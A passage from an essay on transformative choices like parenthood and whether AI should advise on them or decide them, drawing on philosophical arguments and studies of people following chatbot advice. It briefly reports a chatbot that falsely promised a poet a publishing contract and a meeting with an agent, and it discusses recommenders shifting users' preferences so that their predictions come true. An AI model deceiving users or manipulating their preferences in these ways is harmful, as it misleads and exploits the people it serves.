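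The most ambitious proposal he considers comes from medicine. A patient preference predictor uses the preferences of similar patients to estimate what an unconscious patient would choose. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version that would also use the patient's own emails, blogs and social media posts. The bioethicist Schwan has suggested that it might even help justify overruling a conscious patient whose decision conflicts with her deeper commitments. Major medical decisions are often transformative, so a predictor that worked for them might also work for the decision to become a parent.

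Villiger asks what such a program would do with a prospective parent's data. It might count the baby videos she watches and the photographs she takes of her friends' babies, and read what she writes about parenthood in her diary. The program can't predict anything from these facts without a generalisation, for instance that people who watch more baby videos value parenthood more. It has to learn that generalisation from other people, so her personal data only place her in a narrower reference class.

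The program could generalise from her own past instead. Perhaps she has always got more value from the options she wrote about most warmly. But none of those options was parenthood, and if she can't know the value of parenthood, Villiger sees no reason why her warm words about it should predict that value. His dilemma is that the prediction rests either on other people's values for parenthood or on her own values for other things, and he asks how she should decide if the two conflict.

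A defender of Pettigrew can answer that an accurate prediction is evidence about the chooser, whatever data it came from. Villiger's shellfish example supports this, because he lets someone who has never eaten shellfish use the 3 per cent figure as her own risk, even though it comes entirely from other people. If two kinds of evidence about parenthood disagree, the chooser can give more weight to whichever has predicted better in the past. The dilemma therefore adds little to the complaint about missing data.

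It is hard to find out which prediction was better. To check a forecast about parenthood, researchers would have to ask parents, whose values parenthood may already have changed. In Paul's vampire example, everyone who becomes a vampire reports being happy with it, so a program that predicted delight for every candidate would have a perfect record. A human offered the change would still not know whether to accept.

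### Talking to a simulated future self

Villiger then grants, for the sake of argument, that the predictions are accurate. He says the chooser would still be alienated from the person she would become, because knowing how her values will shift doesn't make that person familiar to her.

One possible remedy is to give a woman deciding whether to have a child a digital twin, a language model that developers have trained further on her personal data. They would simulate how having a child would change the twin, and she would then chat with it to get to know herself as a parent. A platform called Future You already lets people explore possible futures in conversation, although its developers stress that it doesn't predict anyone's actual future.

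Villiger thinks we are far from being able to build an accurate twin, partly because parenthood changes people in ways that depend on the particular child. Even an accurate twin would only imitate someone who had been through parenthood, and he sees no reason why talking to it should help more than talking to a real parent who used to be much like the chooser.

The twin resembles the perfect duplicate in Paul's parenthood paper, whose report would let the chooser apply ordinary decision theory, but Paul's duplicate has actually had a child. The twin's answers are another prediction, and putting them in the first person makes them more vivid but adds no evidence.

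### What accuracy leaves unsettled

Villiger's last objection is that no prediction can determine how much weight a person should give to her present and future values. That is a question about what she ought to do, and philosophers disagree about the answer. He concludes that the rational choice would remain undetermined even if everything else went well.

The conclusion is too strong. The weights matter only if present and future values favour different options. If a woman already leans towards having a child, and an accurate prediction shows that she would later be glad she did, having the child is the better option whatever weight she gives to her present and future selves. Weighting is a serious problem for people who are reluctant, such as someone who doesn't want a child now but would be delighted to have one later.

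They think the objection counts mainly against delegating. An AI that makes the choice has to give the later self some weight, so it settles a question on which it has no special authority. An AI that only advises can give the predictions for both selves and say how heavily the later one must count before the answer changes, leaving the woman to set the weight herself.

Alienation isn't a strong reason against consulting an AI either. Someone deciding whether to become a parent doesn't know what parenthood is like before she consults the AI, and she still doesn't know afterwards. Villiger concludes that AI leaves this predicament unchanged, not that it makes it worse. Paul also relies on the kind of evidence an AI could provide. She told Ferriss that choosing for the sake of discovery presupposes enough information to know that the new life will very probably be at least fairly good. An AI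 could supply that information, and the person would still have to ask herself whether she wanted to discover what that life is like.

In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) proposes a design for such an adviser. It would keep one model of the user as she is and another of the person she aspires to be, and its advice would aim to narrow the gap between them. Suppose it reminds a lapsed vegetarian of her ideals when a host offers her meat, and she replies that she no longer holds them. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may really have changed, or she may be making excuses. Holding her to her old values would ignore any real change, but accepting everything she says would indulge every lapse.

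Lang answers with what he calls co-reasoning. The adviser asks the person what has changed and demands better reasons for a sudden, unexplained reversal than for a small change. It can argue with her but not overrule her. This suits a vegetarian, who can explain why she has changed her mind. It helps less before someone has a first child, because the experience that might justify the new values hasn't happened yet.

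### Advice that changes the person who takes it

Keeping the final say may not protect people as well as Bloom supposes. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, uses Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between three ways of entering a new life. People opt when they face a life-changing decision as their own, aware of the life they are giving up. They convert when something coerces them into a new outlook, and they drift when they enter a new life by small steps. Ji argues that AI advice can make converting or drifting look like opting.

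Ji argues that AI advice makes radical uncertainty look ordinary. Ordinary uncertainty concerns facts that better prediction could settle, such as whether a university will admit an applicant, while radical uncertainty concerns futures whose value may change as people live them. A ranked list of careers with a "best fit" at the top can resolve ordinary uncertainty while appearing to have resolved the radical kind too.

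Ji opens with a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry. Over several months a chatbot praised his poems, promised him a 100,000-yuan publishing contract and sent him to meet an agent, who never came. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took them by train to the company's office. The chatbot harmed him mostly through false statements, so the argument is better supported by Ji's other example, in which a student picks computer science because AI makes the degree look valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs the degree used to lead to.

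Pettigrew recommends treating an unknown utility as an ordinary uncertainty, so he would not accept that doing so is a mistake. Ji sides with Paul on this without arguing for it. A more modest version of the complaint holds on either view. An adviser that announces a best fit, without saying whose reports it used or how it weighed present against future values, presents a guess as a finding. Ji wants AI systems to state what they can't know, which values they assume and which alternatives they make harder to see. Ji also points out that a well-connected person can treat the advice as one opinion among many, while someone with few people to ask may have little else to rely on.

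Advice can also become accurate by changing the person who receives it. Villiger takes this point from Sharadin, who notes that a recommender can improve its predictions by shifting people's preferences towards them. If Netflix keeps offering a type of film you only moderately enjoy, you may come to like it, because people tend to grow fond of what they see often. A program that recommends a career wouldn't have to repeat its advice. If you follow it and train as a dentist, the training may give you a dentist's tastes, and your contentment will then count as a success for the program.

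Paul discussed social media in *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021), a podcast episode from the Center for Humane Technology. The episode's summary compares joining a platform to accepting Dracula's offer to become a vampire. Users come to want different things after joining, so people have little basis for deciding beforehand whether to join. Designers who promise to respect users' preferences must also say whether they mean the preferences users had before joining or the ones they have afterwards.

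Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, fears an "autocomplete for life", in which people keep all their options but software decides how to present those options. He compares this to nudging, as when an employer enrols its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Bloom and Paul say that a choice someone else has unobtrusively steered is not autonomous. So Bloom's condition has to cover how the AI selected and presented the data, as well as who made the final choice. Users may also give up the final choice without noticing. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes such cases, in which people repeatedly sought an AI's permission for decisions about dating and careers.

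Koralus doesn't think people can refuse AI's help, because modern life presents too many complicated choices to handle alone. He would rather build AI that asks questions, as Socrates did, and leaves the judgement to the user. Lang doubts that such a system could be neutral, since something has to determine which questions it asks. A chatbot that asks a prospective parent about her career before it asks about loneliness in old age has already influenced what she thinks about.

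## What studies show about deciding on outside advice

Parts of this dispute depend on facts that psychologists can check. Pettigrew's use of parents' reports works only if other people's experience is a good guide to one's own. Bloom expects people to be content with a choice based on data as long as they make it themselves. Most of the relevant experiments concern smaller matters than parenthood, so their value here depends on how far the results apply to larger choices.

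### A stranger's report of a speed date

In one experiment in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert et al. (2009) asked undergraduate women to predict how they would react to a five-minute speed date with a male student. Those who knew only how another undergraduate had reacted to the date were more accurate than those who had information about the date itself. Other people's reactions were also the better guide when 88 undergraduates predicted how they would feel about being evaluated by their peers. According to Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), people who consult someone else's experience, a method known as surrogation, are 30 to 60 per cent more likely to predict their own experience correctly.

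The result supports Pettigrew and Bloom. The women had presumably met plenty of young men before, so they had a lot of experience to draw on, yet a stranger's report was still a better guide than their own imagination. Paul argues that childless people have much less to draw on when they imagine being parents. That ought to make other people's reports more useful by comparison.

The experiments also suggest that people may refuse to delegate partly because they mistakenly distrust the results, an explanation Bloom and Paul doubt. Participants and independent judges wrongly expected information about the event to be the better guide. Time reported that people still preferred their own predictions even after seeing how poor those predictions had been.

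The sample was only 25 women, though, and a speed date is a weak stand-in for parenthood. A five-minute date is a familiar kind of experience that leaves a woman's tastes unchanged, so she rates it by the same values she had when she predicted her rating, whereas a mother may have been changed by the experience she is rating. The women's informants were also fellow students who had reacted to the same event, while parents report on different children. Even a perfect forecast would not answer Paul's point that testimony can't teach anyone what an experience is like.

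### Letting a coin decide

In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2020) studied a much cruder source of guidance, the coin toss. In 2013 he opened a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. One side meant making a change, such as quitting a job, and the other meant leaving things as they were for at least two months. He collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 415 about having a child and 42 about adopting, and sent surveys two and six months later.

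After two months, 63 per cent of those who replied had done what the coin indicated. This overstates the coin's influence, because about half would have matched the coin even if they had ignored it. On questions that outside raters considered important, the figure was 56 per cent. On these questions, a toss in favour of change raised the share of people who changed by about 11 percentage points.

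People who made a change were happier afterwards, but they may have differed from the others to begin with. Levitt got round this by using the toss, which was random:

effect of changing = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

Heads here means a toss in favour of change. For important questions, the estimated effect on happiness at six months was 2.15 points on a ten-point scale. The whole heads group was only about 0.24 points happier than the whole tails group, and dividing that gap by the 0.112 difference in shares gives the estimate (0.241 ÷ 0.112 ≈ 2.15). This method attributes the entire gap to the minority whom the coin swayed. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.9 to 3.4 points, and at two months there was no clear effect on reported happiness.

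Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about large changes. If they had been undecided and had judged their prospects accurately, expected utility theory would predict that they would be equally well off on average whether they changed or stayed put.

This gives Bloom some support, since people who let a coin toss influence important decisions did not seem to be worse off for it. But they were volunteers who were already undecided and willing to toss a coin. They tended to be young, male and highly educated, and many were fans of Levitt's *Freakonomics* books and podcast. People who had followed the coin were also more likely to answer the surveys. Levitt estimates that this could account for about a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions at two months, and 25 to 30 per cent at six months.

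A more basic limit is that everyone in Levitt's experiment tossed a coin, so he had no comparison group of people who decided alone. The gain in happiness is therefore evidence for making changes, not for delegating the decision. On his figures, an adviser who recommended every important change would have done better than the coin.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about parenthood. Among the important questions, only quitting a job and ending a relationship individually showed a clear gain in happiness. The six-month estimate for having a child was a loss of 0.45 points, with a range from a loss of about 3 to a gain of about 2. A couple who started trying for a baby after the toss could not normally have become parents within six months, so their answers generally could not reflect life with a child.

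### Following a chatbot's advice

Unlike a coin, a chatbot can give reasons for its advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues report a randomised trial they ran for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. A representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for 20 minutes each. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies.

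Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal question reported following the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5 per cent of the hobby group, whose chatbot also made suggestions. People were somewhat less likely to follow advice about careers (65 per cent) than about health (73 per cent). The stakes made no clear difference, and more than 60 per cent of those given high-stakes advice followed it.

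The advice did not make people noticeably better off. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal question reported lower well-being than those who had talked about hobbies, but by the follow-up the difference had disappeared. Those who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but the same was true in the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues caution that people who were motivated to change their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

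The trial supports Bloom's view that people will act on a machine's advice about personal matters. It gives less support to the idea that following the advice will make them happier. However, the chatbot had no data on how similar people's lives had turned out, which the imagined AI in Bloom and Paul's job example uses. Participants whose chatbot had their personal details followed its advice slightly more often than those with the impersonal version (77.7 against 73.6 per cent). They also reported slightly higher well-being at follow-up, though no higher than the hobby group.

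The trial could not separate people who thought the advice over before following it from people who simply obeyed, and it relied on their own accounts of what they had done.

Those accounts may exaggerate the influence of advice. Maier and colleagues had people make a donation decision with real consequences after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person, or without advice. The chatbot received higher ratings, but donations did not differ between the three conditions. *Tailored to you* (2026) also cites evidence that few people adopt moral advice when an AI justifies it badly. That would be consistent with people seeking advice but still using their own judgement.

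### Asking AI to decide

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied what people type to chatbots of their own accord. They count a request as treating the AI as an oracle if it asks for an interpretation, a verdict, a decision or a ready-made message about a personal matter. "What should my fitness goals be?" counts, but asking for ways to identify fitness goals does not. For decisions, this distinction is close to the one between delegating and consulting.

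Researchers used a language model to classify about 68,000 prompts from two public collections, one from 2023–24 and the other from 2026. In both, people who wanted help choosing what to do asked the AI to choose in about 45 per cent of requests, and asked for options or approaches in the rest. When people wanted to understand someone or to judge whether something was right, they asked for an answer instead of a range of views in over 90 per cent of requests.

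To follow individuals over time, Cheng and colleagues also analysed 140,834 messages that 52 Americans had sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of oracle requests rose steadily. Its correlation with time was 0.80, which measures how consistent the rise was, not how large. Requests for a decision became more common and requests for options less common. The evidence for a trend is weaker in the 2023–24 public collection, where interpretations and verdicts took up a growing share of personal questions but requests for decisions did not clearly increase.

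Only 12 of the 52 people correctly named their most frequent kind of request to AI. Asking the AI to decide was the most common kind overall, but came fourth in people's own estimates. After seeing the analysis, 35 expressed surprise and 19 said they intended to rely on AI less in this way. One asked whether they were giving their autonomy to ChatGPT. Another said that under stress or when facing big decisions, "I tend to just ask AI to make decisions for me". But 25 thought they used AI about the right amount, and 23 thought they used it too much.

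These reactions support the view, shared by Bloom and Paul, that people want to make their own decisions. They also suggest that people can give up some of that control without noticing. However, the analysis showed people their oracle use under the label "Tell me what to think or do", which may have encouraged some of the discomfort. The 52 people also regularly used AI for personal matters and had agreed to share their records for analysis.

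A request for a decision also doesn't prove that the AI made it. Someone who types "Should I take the job?" may ignore the reply. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's feelings about the result of a coin toss reflected what they already preferred. A disappointing reply could likewise show her what she wants.

In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a personal decision with either an AI or what they believed was a fellow participant. Requests for a decision made up 13.9 per cent of messages to the AI and 8.1 per cent of messages to the supposed human. This counts against the idea that people are generally reluctant to rely on algorithms, at least among those who use online survey sites. But the supposed human was really an AI playing a human, so its style of reply may explain some of the difference.

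*Who's in Charge?* gives a much larger count, based on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude during one week of December 2025. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone values, the main figures measure the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation has severe potential for distorted action if the user hands over many decisions across different parts of life.

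Severe potential of any one kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential. Signs that someone had acted against their values, such as regret over sending a message the AI had written, appeared in about one in 5,600 of all conversations. That is probably an underestimate, since people who regret a decision months later rarely return to the same conversation to say so.

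The low rates may reassure Bloom, because under this definition a person who follows an AI's advice is not disempowered if she acts on her own values. The rates are less relevant to Paul's stricter idea of authenticity. The definition is also hard to apply to a transformative choice, because having a child may conflict with the values a woman had when she decided but fit the ones she has as a parent.

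### Wanting an adviser but not a substitute

People's choice of adviser indicates more directly what they want from advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. One recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons the participant cared less about. The third argued from the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

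Participants were asked which adviser they would consult about a similar dilemma. They chose the one that used their values to argue against their favoured option 40 per cent of the time, the one that matched both their values and their favoured option 31 per cent of the time, and the one that matched only the option 29 per cent of the time. They seem to have wanted help thinking the choice through, which is closer to Paul's picture of choosing than to simply taking the highest-scoring option. But Park and colleagues inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire and did not ask participants what they would do, so some may have preferred the "opposite" adviser because it recommended what they already wanted.

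Participants then considered new tasks, such as responding to a conflict with someone close to them or screening job candidates, and could turn down all three advisers. They did so 12 per cent of the time when the adviser would only be consulted, 27 per cent when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38 per cent when it would act for them. The consulting and acting figures are directly comparable because they come from the same six tasks. People whose values were more sharply ranked were more likely to refuse advice and drafts.

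The increase from 12 to 38 per cent is good evidence that people distinguish consulting from delegating, and that many care about keeping the decision. Still, they were willing to let an AI act in 62 per cent of cases. The tasks were hypothetical, and participants chose without seeing what the adviser would do, so some refusals may reflect caution about an unknown result. Bloom could accept all these figures. To support Paul against him, researchers would need to show that people who keep the decision and trust the data still want to understand what each life would be like.

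A study by Cheng and colleagues addresses that question a little more directly. They showed 200 people pairs of chatbot replies to personal questions, one giving a direct answer and the other leaving more of the thinking to the user. People preferred the direct answer when asked which reply they liked better, but chose the other when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation.
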